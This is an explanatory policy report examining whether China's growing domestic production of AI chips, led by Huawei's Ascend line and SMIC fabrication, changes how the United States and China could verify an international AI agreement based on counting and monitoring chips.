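# Does China's domestic production of AI chips change whether the United States and China could verify an AI agreement?

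## What a US-China verification regime would check, and why it starts with chips

In arms control, verification means the declarations, inspections and technical checks that each party to an agreement uses to test whether the other is complying. Researchers have outlined several verification regimes for artificial intelligence (AI), because a deal between the United States and China would depend on facts about each country's data centers that the other cannot see for itself. No such regime exists. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to keep talking about AI safety and have proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The regimes researchers have outlined go much further, and most start with chips.

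### Chips, training runs and H100-equivalents

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese line. These chips differ from the processor in a phone because they have circuits that multiply large tables of numbers very fast, and they come with a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They therefore add up the computing capacity of a whole cluster.

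A training run is the computation that produces a model. Chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Running the finished model is called inference.

Analysts add up chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The MIRI draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and forbid runs above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one,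 if they used 8-bit numbers and ran at half their top speed.

The unit leaves out memory, which also limits what a cluster can train. Scher and colleagues therefore add a second cap, so that an unmonitored cluster may not exceed either the speed or the memory of sixteen H100s. They list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 among the systems that would exceed the cap. On paper, the rules cover Chinese chips as readily as American ones. The dependence on one supply chain arises later, when someone has to count the chips.

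### Why count chips at all

Governments worried about dangerous AI would presumably rather limit what a system can do than the amount of computation used to train it, and so would Scher and colleagues. But nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspecting the trained model doesn't solve the problem either, because current techniques are inadequate for verifying a model's inner workings to another party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*.

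Of the ingredients of AI, chips are the one that can't be copied as easily as data and algorithms. The scientists on the UN board point out that large-scale training takes physical machines in data centers, that a state can withhold hardware in a way it cannot withhold an idea, that computing power can be measured, and that few companies have enough of it to matter. Trained models are as easy to copy as algorithms. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the top openly released models are about a terabyte each, small enough to fit on one ordinary disk, and argues that a state that really had deleted a dangerous model might never be able to prove it.

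Barnett also explains why the proposals focus more on training than on use. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and then run on a few. A rule about use would therefore have to cover nearly every installation, not only the large ones that a rule about training has to cover.

Compute is only a proxy for a model's ability, though, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years at the low rate and about three at the high rate. This would be a problem for verification whoever made the chips, but it makes counting them more important, because a smaller leak from a factory would be enough to supply a forbidden run.

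### A test case: declare the big runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a reference agreement concrete enough to test. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and neither could carry out such a run unless it was open to monitoring. The agreement sets no limit on the size of a run, so it would only give each side warning of large runs, while the MIRI draft would stop them altogether. Daley's agreement is therefore weaker, but probably easier for two rivals to accept.

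In outline, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, would receive narrow extracts from those records and compare them with chip inventories and the results of other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it would request access to the site. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. The whole process has to be fast enough to raise a warning before a developer finishes and copies the model.

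Daley's main worry is that the access needed for such checks also exposes secrets. But the scheme also depends on an inventory of chips, because logs from ten declared data centers don't show what happens in an undeclared eleventh. The secretariat needs a list of chips that does not come solely from the state it is checking, and a Chinese supply chain matters because it affects where that list could come from.

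### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) builds on a grouping in the MIRI draft to split the work into three tasks, and sorts the measures from eight published proposals under them.

| Task | The task succeeds when | Measures in the proposals include |
|---|---|---|
| Bring new chips under monitoring | every new chip that the agreement covers goes into a monitored facility | tracking chips from the factory, inspecting plants, keeping a register of chip locations |
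| Find existing hidden chips | no stock of chips big enough to break the rules stays undetected | satellites, electricity records, human intelligence, protection for whistleblowers |
| Stop monitored chips from breaking the rules | no monitored facility violates the agreement | resident inspectors, cameras, security features in the chip, re-running declared computations |

These tasks depend on one another. If inspectors can track every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, they only need to search for hidden chips once, at the start of the agreement. Otherwise, new chips could be hidden later, and inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

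The search for data centers is the weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can mostly find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts of power. Below that, the cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a hotel's. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they cannot rule out that one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected. Whether a site of that size matters depends on the threshold negotiators set, and the four proposals with a numerical ceiling on training differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

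Governments have a blunt fallback for the other two tasks. They can halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot track and cut the power to any data center whose workloads inspectors cannot check, but they have no comparable option for a building that nobody has found.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out all these measures properly at home. They do not model how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, which is most of the difficulty when the two countries have rival chip industries.

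### What a state can check alone

Some verification methods, such as photographing a cooling plant by satellite, don't require the other country's permission. Arms-control treaties call these methods national technical means, and in several Cold War agreements, including SALT I and the INF Treaty, Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's. Drones and aircraft can observe more than satellites but need access to the airspace. Getting electricity records requires a utility company's help, and sending inspectors, installing cameras or re-running declared computations requires the host government's cooperation.

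How easily an activity can be detected has affected what treaties cover. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

Supply records fall between the two kinds of method. When a Chinese company buys chips from a foreign supplier, some of the paperwork stays outside China, and American officials may be able to use it without asking Beijing. Barnett writes that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial intelligence and supply-chain records that would otherwise help to trace them. A chip made in China and sold to a Chinese buyer could be legal and still leave outsiders almost as little evidence. The United States would then need Chinese cooperation for some of the counting it might once have done alone.

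### Three ways to check a claim

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are doing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. The paper, published by the Safe AI Forum in November, has Chinese, American and European authors. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo gives examples of claims that a deal to pace AI development might rest on. One is that a given set of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Another is that the model on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests.

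Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. The UN board's brief offers methods that fit these labels, at least loosely:

- Audits by people are the obvious case of oversight. They require some access and some trust.
- Proof would suit cryptographic records, which are difficult to falsify, so that less hangs on the honesty of whoever hands them over.
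- Infrastructure could mean power meters that detect tampering, chips that report on their own activity, or neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together.

Any method that uses equipment depends on whoever built it. So far, the pilots Amodo describes, its own and one by the startup Lucid Computing, run on racks of Nvidia H200s and H100s.

None of these approaches is finished, and experts disagree widely about the hardware. The UN board heard both that building verification into AI hardware would take tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, and that it was impossible. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought the narrower job of verifying rules on AI in data centers was possible within a few years, given serious effort.

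### The assumption of a single supply chain

Proposals for counting new chips rely on the small number of plants that made them when the proposals were written. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that inspectors would have to monitor fewer than 20 fabrication plants. They preferred tracking chips to watching data centers alone, because a rival state could build secret data centers or split one training run across several sites.

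The MIRI draft lists the main companies that AI chip production depends on. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and they see no alternative to TSMC at a comparable scale for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor.

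Scher and colleagues acknowledged that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips", but still thought it quite feasible to monitor production. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten considered the AI chip supply chain unlikely to disperse in the coming years. A month later, Barnett also described it as extremely concentrated, but warned that tracking new chips would become substantially harder if it spread out. China is making a growing share of its own AI chips.

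The supply chain's narrowness offers two separate advantages. First, there are few plants, so inspectors have few places to watch and a secret copy would be hard to build. Second, the key plants are outside China, so the United States and its partners can hope to see what goes to China and can refuse to send it. A Chinese supply chain might keep the first advantage, since advanced chipmaking is difficult and conspicuous everywhere, but it cannot keep the second. If the fallback of halting production were needed at a plant in China, only Beijing could order it.

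Each task raises a different question. For new chips, the question is whether foreign inspectors could know about every Chinese factory and count its output as reliably as they could count TSMC's. For hidden chips, the United States would have to estimate how many chips China had made before any agreement began, with fewer foreign sales records to start from, and then find the ones missing from the declaration. For chips already under monitoring, the question is whether either government could trust a check that runs on hardware the other side designed. China would have faced this problem with Nvidia's chips under any of these proposals, and the United States would now face it too, with Huawei's chips.

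## How much of its AI computing power China makes itself

The importance of China's domestic chip supply chain to verification depends on how much of the country's AI computing power it supplies. Published estimates of the domestic share range from about a third to more than half, largely because they measure different things. Market share counts chips sold over a given period. The share of new compute weights those chips by their computing power. The share of installed compute includes chips accumulated over the years, and some analysts add the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

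### Chips sold

The most recent sales figures come from the market research firm IDC and cover the first half of 2026. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 data-center AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and had 34 percent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from somewhat more than 300,000, and had 28 percent of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3.

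Those five Chinese companies account for 47 percent of sales. Smaller Chinese makers and any foreign ones besides Nvidia share the remaining 19 percent, so the domestic share was between 47 and 66 percent. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put it above half in July, which is consistent with that range.

Huawei claims a larger share. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia in China, going by the data Huawei can count, but conceded that Nvidia's share there is hard to measure, according to 东方财富网's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026), a report on the financial news site East Money. 凤凰网's *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026), a post by a technology news account on the Phoenix portal, puts Huawei's share at 50 percent and Nvidia's at 8 percent. It credits unnamed institutions and Huawei's own conference, and doesn't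 explain what they counted. IDC's figures are firmer, if only because they include unit numbers for both companies.

Xu also said that Huawei cannot meet demand at home and therefore has no plan to sell widely abroad. Almost every Ascend chip stays in China, though a few other countries have received very small quantities.

### Compute added in a year

A sales share counts weak and strong chips equally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tried in early 2026 to count every chip Chinese companies had access to, converts each model to H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. By its figures, a Huawei Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, the older 910B about 0.34 and a T-Head chip about 0.15. Nvidia's chips in China vary even more, from about 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits, to 1 for the H200.

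The Chinese share of the computing power sold in IDC's half-year therefore depends heavily on which chip models were included. If all of Nvidia's chips were H200s and all of Huawei's were 910Bs, the five Chinese companies supplied about 28 percent of the computing power that they and Nvidia shipped. If Nvidia sold only H20s and Huawei only 910Cs, the Chinese companies supplied more than 80 percent. The real mix lies somewhere in between, but IDC's totals don't show where, so they are of little use for a treaty that limits computing power.

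Some analysts have estimated Huawei's yearly output in compute terms and compared it with American supply. The result is lopsided:

- The Council on Foreign Relations assumed, generously, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. That would still amount to only 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in the first of those years, 4 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.
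- The research group Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output below 4 percent of Nvidia's worldwide supply, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on China's use of foreign cloud computing.
- The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, the B300 being a recent Nvidia chip. Its figure for the United States was 6.89 million, which puts Huawei between 1 and 2.3 percent.

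IFP's range may be too low. ChinaTalk counts the B200, which is similar to the B300, as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, IFP expected Huawei to produce between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2026. But by IDC's count, Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in six months. Those would be worth about 190,000 H100-equivalents if they were all 910Bs and 440,000 if they were all 910Cs. Many may have come from existing stock or been weak models, but if not, Huawei is beating IFP's forecast.

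The estimators' views on export controls may also affect their figures. IFP has called for tighter limits on China's access to foreign chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations piece argues for keeping export controls. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who credits the controls with holding China back, calculates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. A low figure for Huawei supports the case that the controls work. I wouldn't discard the numbers for that reason, since both companies' published specifications show Nvidia's lead per chip, but few people have an incentive to look for production missing from the estimates.

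SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, is much more optimistic. It estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to Huawei's Ascend processors. With small improvements in yield, SMIC could make several million using much less of that capacity. But a die is only the bare processor, and it needs memory to become a usable AI chip. Epoch AI considers the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be Huawei's main obstacle, so China could have plenty of dies and still ship few chips.

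None of these ratios shows how much of its AI computing power China makes itself, because Nvidia sells to the whole world. Huawei could make 4 percent as much as Nvidia and still supply half of what China gets.

### Compute installed or within reach

ChinaTalk's total for China is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It comes from four channels:

| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of total |
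|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Chinese companies supplied about a third of the compute that China could use, or half of the compute physically in China. Negotiators would use the first figure if an agreement covered chips by who uses them, and the second if it covered chips by location. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000.

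The domestic figure comes mainly from company reports and Epoch AI's data, so it is more reliable than the figures for smuggling and rental. It still assumes that the chips perform as advertised, and ChinaTalk has doubts about that. It also counts a chip as domestic if a Chinese company designed it, even if the processor inside was made abroad. Some were, because Chinese designers have used shell companies to get past the customer checks of foreign chip factories. Chinese plants therefore made somewhat less than the table suggests, and a foreign manufacturer should have production records for at least the processors made abroad.

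In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the models they train and serve, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only afterwards, but Corvino admits to a good deal of guesswork, and two such rough estimates could easily agree by luck.

ServerNews reports that IFP's estimate was 4.6 million H100-equivalents by October. IFP and ChinaTalk give about the same figure for rented compute, so nearly all of the difference between their estimates is in chips inside China. If both estimates were right, the computing power of those chips would have had to double in well under a year. IDC's count of shipments comes to at most 1.2 million H100-equivalents for the companies it names. Unless smuggling was enormous, IFP and ChinaTalk must be counting differently.

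IFP also forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with American designs making up about 65 percent. That leaves roughly 35 percent for Chinese designs, only slightly more than in ChinaTalk's tally. Huawei's growth barely raises the Chinese share because IFP expected the foreign channels to grow nearly as fast.

### Licensed imports

Legal purchases are the easiest part to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Washington's rules have shaped what Chinese companies bought. Before October 2022, they could buy Nvidia's A100. For the next year they bought the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips, and after that the H20. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure somewhat understates the H20s' usefulness, since the H20 has unusually fast memory and may outperform an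 H100 at running finished models.

Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell the much stronger H200 to China. According to ServerNews, exporters must show that the sales don't disadvantage American buyers, Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States.

Beijing has been more reluctant than Washington to let American chips into China. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington lifted its own ban in July 2025. Chinese companies now need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that American rules permit, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its total because regulators were holding them up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), a study of American technology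 controls, describes this as a deliberate sacrifice by Beijing, which is trying to do without American chips to build up its own industry.

When Beijing turns away an Nvidia H200 in favor of a Huawei Ascend, China gets less computing power. It also gets a chip with hardly any foreign paperwork, whereas the H200 has gone through an American seller, license and test.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute at the time. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute.

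Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. One method tracks chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. It starts from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

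The other estimate is based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Building on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, judging from journalists' reports) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. The result is 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

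This agreement is only partly reassuring, because two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions, and neither is settled. Prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when news of that case broke.

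Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, but allows that none of them may have gone to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) has since used corporate records to trace the ownership of an importer of the same size, and describes two other routes to China, through Chinese universities and through resale in Southeast Asia. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology.

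Newer evidence points toward the upper part of Epoch AI's range. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, that is around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips are recent and do more work per watt. Part of their case comes from customs data. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000, a price only AI servers reach.

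Nearly all of this evidence exists because the chips crossed a border or passed through a foreign company, which doesn't happen when Huawei delivers chips within China.

### Rented compute and the November rule

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all have access to data centers in Southeast Asia, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use a million H100-equivalents this way, but this is its least certain figure. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies based in China, and none would answer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably in the lower part of that range.

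Chinese labs seem able to use these chips for large training runs despite the distance. The chips in a training run need fast links to one another, but the engineers who start the run can be in Beijing. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because of the delay in sending data so far. American officials evidently took the possibility of remote training seriously. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

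*New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted the practice in November 2026. According to Rhodium Group, the rule closes the loophole for renting American compute in overseas data centers, requires licenses for five countries with a high risk of diversion, most of them in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They also note that a Chinese company may still build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

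IFP made its 2027 forecast before the rule and expected rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Without rented chips, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents inside the country, about half of them from Chinese-designed chips. The rule could therefore raise the domestic share of China's computing power from a third to a half, even if Huawei made no more chips than forecast.

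### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese chips have been used to train leading models much less than their sales would suggest. Epoch AI looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware. Li wrote in July 2026 that domestic chips had more than half of the market but that Nvidia still dominated frontier training. Chinese chips presumably handle a larger share of the computing used to run finished models.

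Huawei wants to change that. Xu admits that its individual chips suffer from the manufacturing processes available to it, so the company connects very large numbers of them. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip unit HiSilicon, says a cluster of 256,000 Ascend cards now in testing is meant for the six or seven Chinese labs that will train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. He also says the software gap with Nvidia, the biggest obstacle two years ago, has nearly closed. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original schedule, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). But Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as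 much as nine months behind their competitors.

Chinese chips could reach a treaty's limits long before they catch up with Nvidia's. About 21 Ascend 910Cs have the computing power of sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. If each card in Huawei's planned cluster performed half as many operations per second as an H100, the cluster would reach that draft's absolute ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two hours. The argument that Chinese chips aren't good enough to matter would be stronger under an agreement with a ceiling a thousand times higher.

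### Where the gap could be in 2030

Estimates of the current American lead in compute vary with what they include. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9 to 1, while IFP counts a 16-fold advantage in compute for training. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and projects that ratio to 2030 under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production:

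| US policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sells China remote access through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforces controls on rental and smuggling, and withdraws H200 licenses | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Chinese production makes a modest difference in the permissive scenario, because Chinese firms can rent the computing power they can't produce. Under strict controls it makes a more than threefold difference, and Rhodium calls it the dominant variable by the end of the decade. Rhodium expects Washington to settle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep it from committing to either.

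Strict controls would probably give the United States its largest lead but also the least information about what China has, because most of China's new chips would come from Chinese factories.

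## The Chinese chip supply chain and what outsiders can see of it

A chip that Huawei makes and sells inside China never has to go through foreign customs, but outsiders can still find evidence of its production. Its processor is made in a very large plant equipped mostly with foreign machines, and few companies can supply its memory. This section follows one current product, the Ascend 950, from design to data center to show where American analysts now get their information and which sources they could lose.

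### Design

Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, designs the Ascend line. The Ascend 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimeters each in one package. Huawei publishes the speed, memory and launch date of its chips years ahead, so outsiders know quite well what it plans to make, but they know less about how it will make them. Tom's Hardware noted that when Huawei announced the 950, it did not disclose which plant would make the processor, how it would package the chip or how it made the memory.

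Chip designers also need specialized software, much of it American. Washington restricted sales of that software to China in 2025 and then backed down, according to Rhodium Group's July 2025 note *Back to the Future*. The software matters little for verification, because a license shows at most that a design exists, and Huawei already announces its designs.

Analysts try to fill the gaps using published specifications. The previous model, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Larger dies are more likely to contain defects, so Epoch AI interprets the 950's smaller dies as a sign that Huawei now relies on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of Huawei's output, McGuire notes that the 950 is slower than the 910C and suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all the older chips and SMIC few or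 none. Both explanations are plausible, but neither helps much with counting chips.

### Wafer fabrication

A chip plant prints dozens of dies at a time on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters across. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as the only Chinese contract chipmaker in the 7-nanometer class, the generation of manufacturing used for Ascend chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), placed all of China's active 7-nanometer production in a single SMIC plant in Shanghai, SN2.

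There may be more than one plant by now. SMIC had planned for roughly 42,500 wafers a month at SN2, but CSIS's sources said it was aiming for 50,000 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2025. CSIS could not tell whether SMIC would fit the extra production into SN2 or move some of it to a second plant, SN1. Huawei has also been building a network of chip plants under other company names.

SMIC prints its wafers with lithography machines from ASML, which it stockpiled before the Netherlands restricted their export in 2023. It also needs machines for etching, depositing thin layers and finding defects, and CSIS identified American machines of these kinds as the real bottleneck. Foreign companies were still maintaining some of SMIC's equipment in mid-2025, and Rhodium Group names ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron among them. Toolmakers could therefore be good sources of information, since they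 know what they sold, and their engineers presumably learn where a machine is and how heavily its owner uses it.

The capacity and revenue figures in SMIC's company filings cover every kind of chip it makes, so outsiders can't use them to calculate how many Ascend dies it produces. SMIC reported that it ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*.

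Satellite images are better evidence, at least of where the plants are. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, includes pictures of an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers between two SMIC buildings. One building was on the US Entity List and worked on advanced chips, while the other could still import foreign machines because it officially made only older chips. The report also shows unlisted plants being built beside listed ones elsewhere in China, including one across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker in Huawei's network. The images don't show what moves along the track, but inspectors could at least insist on treating the two buildings as one.

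Customs records have a similar limit. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American machines legally by promising to make only older chips, and Huawei's plant in Dongguan had also acquired such equipment. According to CSIS's industry sources, machines from all three had moved to SN2 by early 2025. The import records would have shown that the machines were in China but given the wrong address. People in the industry gave CSIS the correct address within months of the sale.

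Even if American intelligence knew exactly how many wafers SN2 produced, the number of working chips would remain uncertain because estimates of the yield differ. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of the large dies used in the 910C. Its sources said that about 20 percent of them worked fully, while the *Financial Times* reported 40 percent. Each 910C needs two good dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during packaging. If SMIC used all 50,000 wafers a month for the 910C, it would make 300,000 chips a month at the lower yield and 600,000 at the higher, a difference of 3.6 million chips a year.

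SMIC does not devote the whole line to Ascend, because it also has to make chips for Huawei's phones and telecom equipment. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the many other companies that want a share.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

For a while, Huawei also got Ascend dies from TSMC. American rules had cut it off from TSMC in 2020, but it used intermediaries, two of which Rhodium Group identifies as the chip design companies Sophgo and PowerAir. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei this way. McGuire puts the number at nearly three million in 2023 and 2024.

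TSMC's records must have covered every one of those wafers, but they did not identify the real customer. Foreign records can therefore give an accurate count of chips and still attribute them to the wrong owner.

A teardown helped establish where the 910C's dies came from. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, obtained a 910C and completed its first analyses that August. It found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. Teardowns can also reveal progress inside China. TechInsights confirmed SMIC's newest process, N+3, by examining a Huawei phone processor, and Epoch AI says that the Ascend 950 uses the same process. But a teardown covers only one or a few chips, so it can't show how many others SMIC made.

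The hidden supply distorted estimates of what China could make. In 2025, US government analysts put Huawei's capacity for the year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others who accounted for the TSMC dies projected 700,000 or more. Rhodium Group blames the late discovery of the intermediaries for much of this confusion.

In January 2025 the United States introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that it makes manufacturers like TSMC check more carefully the companies that order chips and the contractors that package them. If the rule works, Huawei's output will be easier to estimate in one way, because all its new dies will come from China. But investigators will have no TSMC records of those dies to consult.

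### Memory

The Ascend's memory has come from a much wider range of suppliers. The United States restricted HBM sales to all of China in December 2024, but news of the plan had leaked in August, and Chinese companies stocked up before the restrictions came, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks and that Huawei will use up the last of its share in 2026.

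After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and the much smaller XMC. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) says CXMT has three large plants. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that by October the company was preparing to start regular production, even though only 20 to 30 percent of the output was usable. The yield figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, so it deserves about as much confidence as the disputed figures for SMIC.

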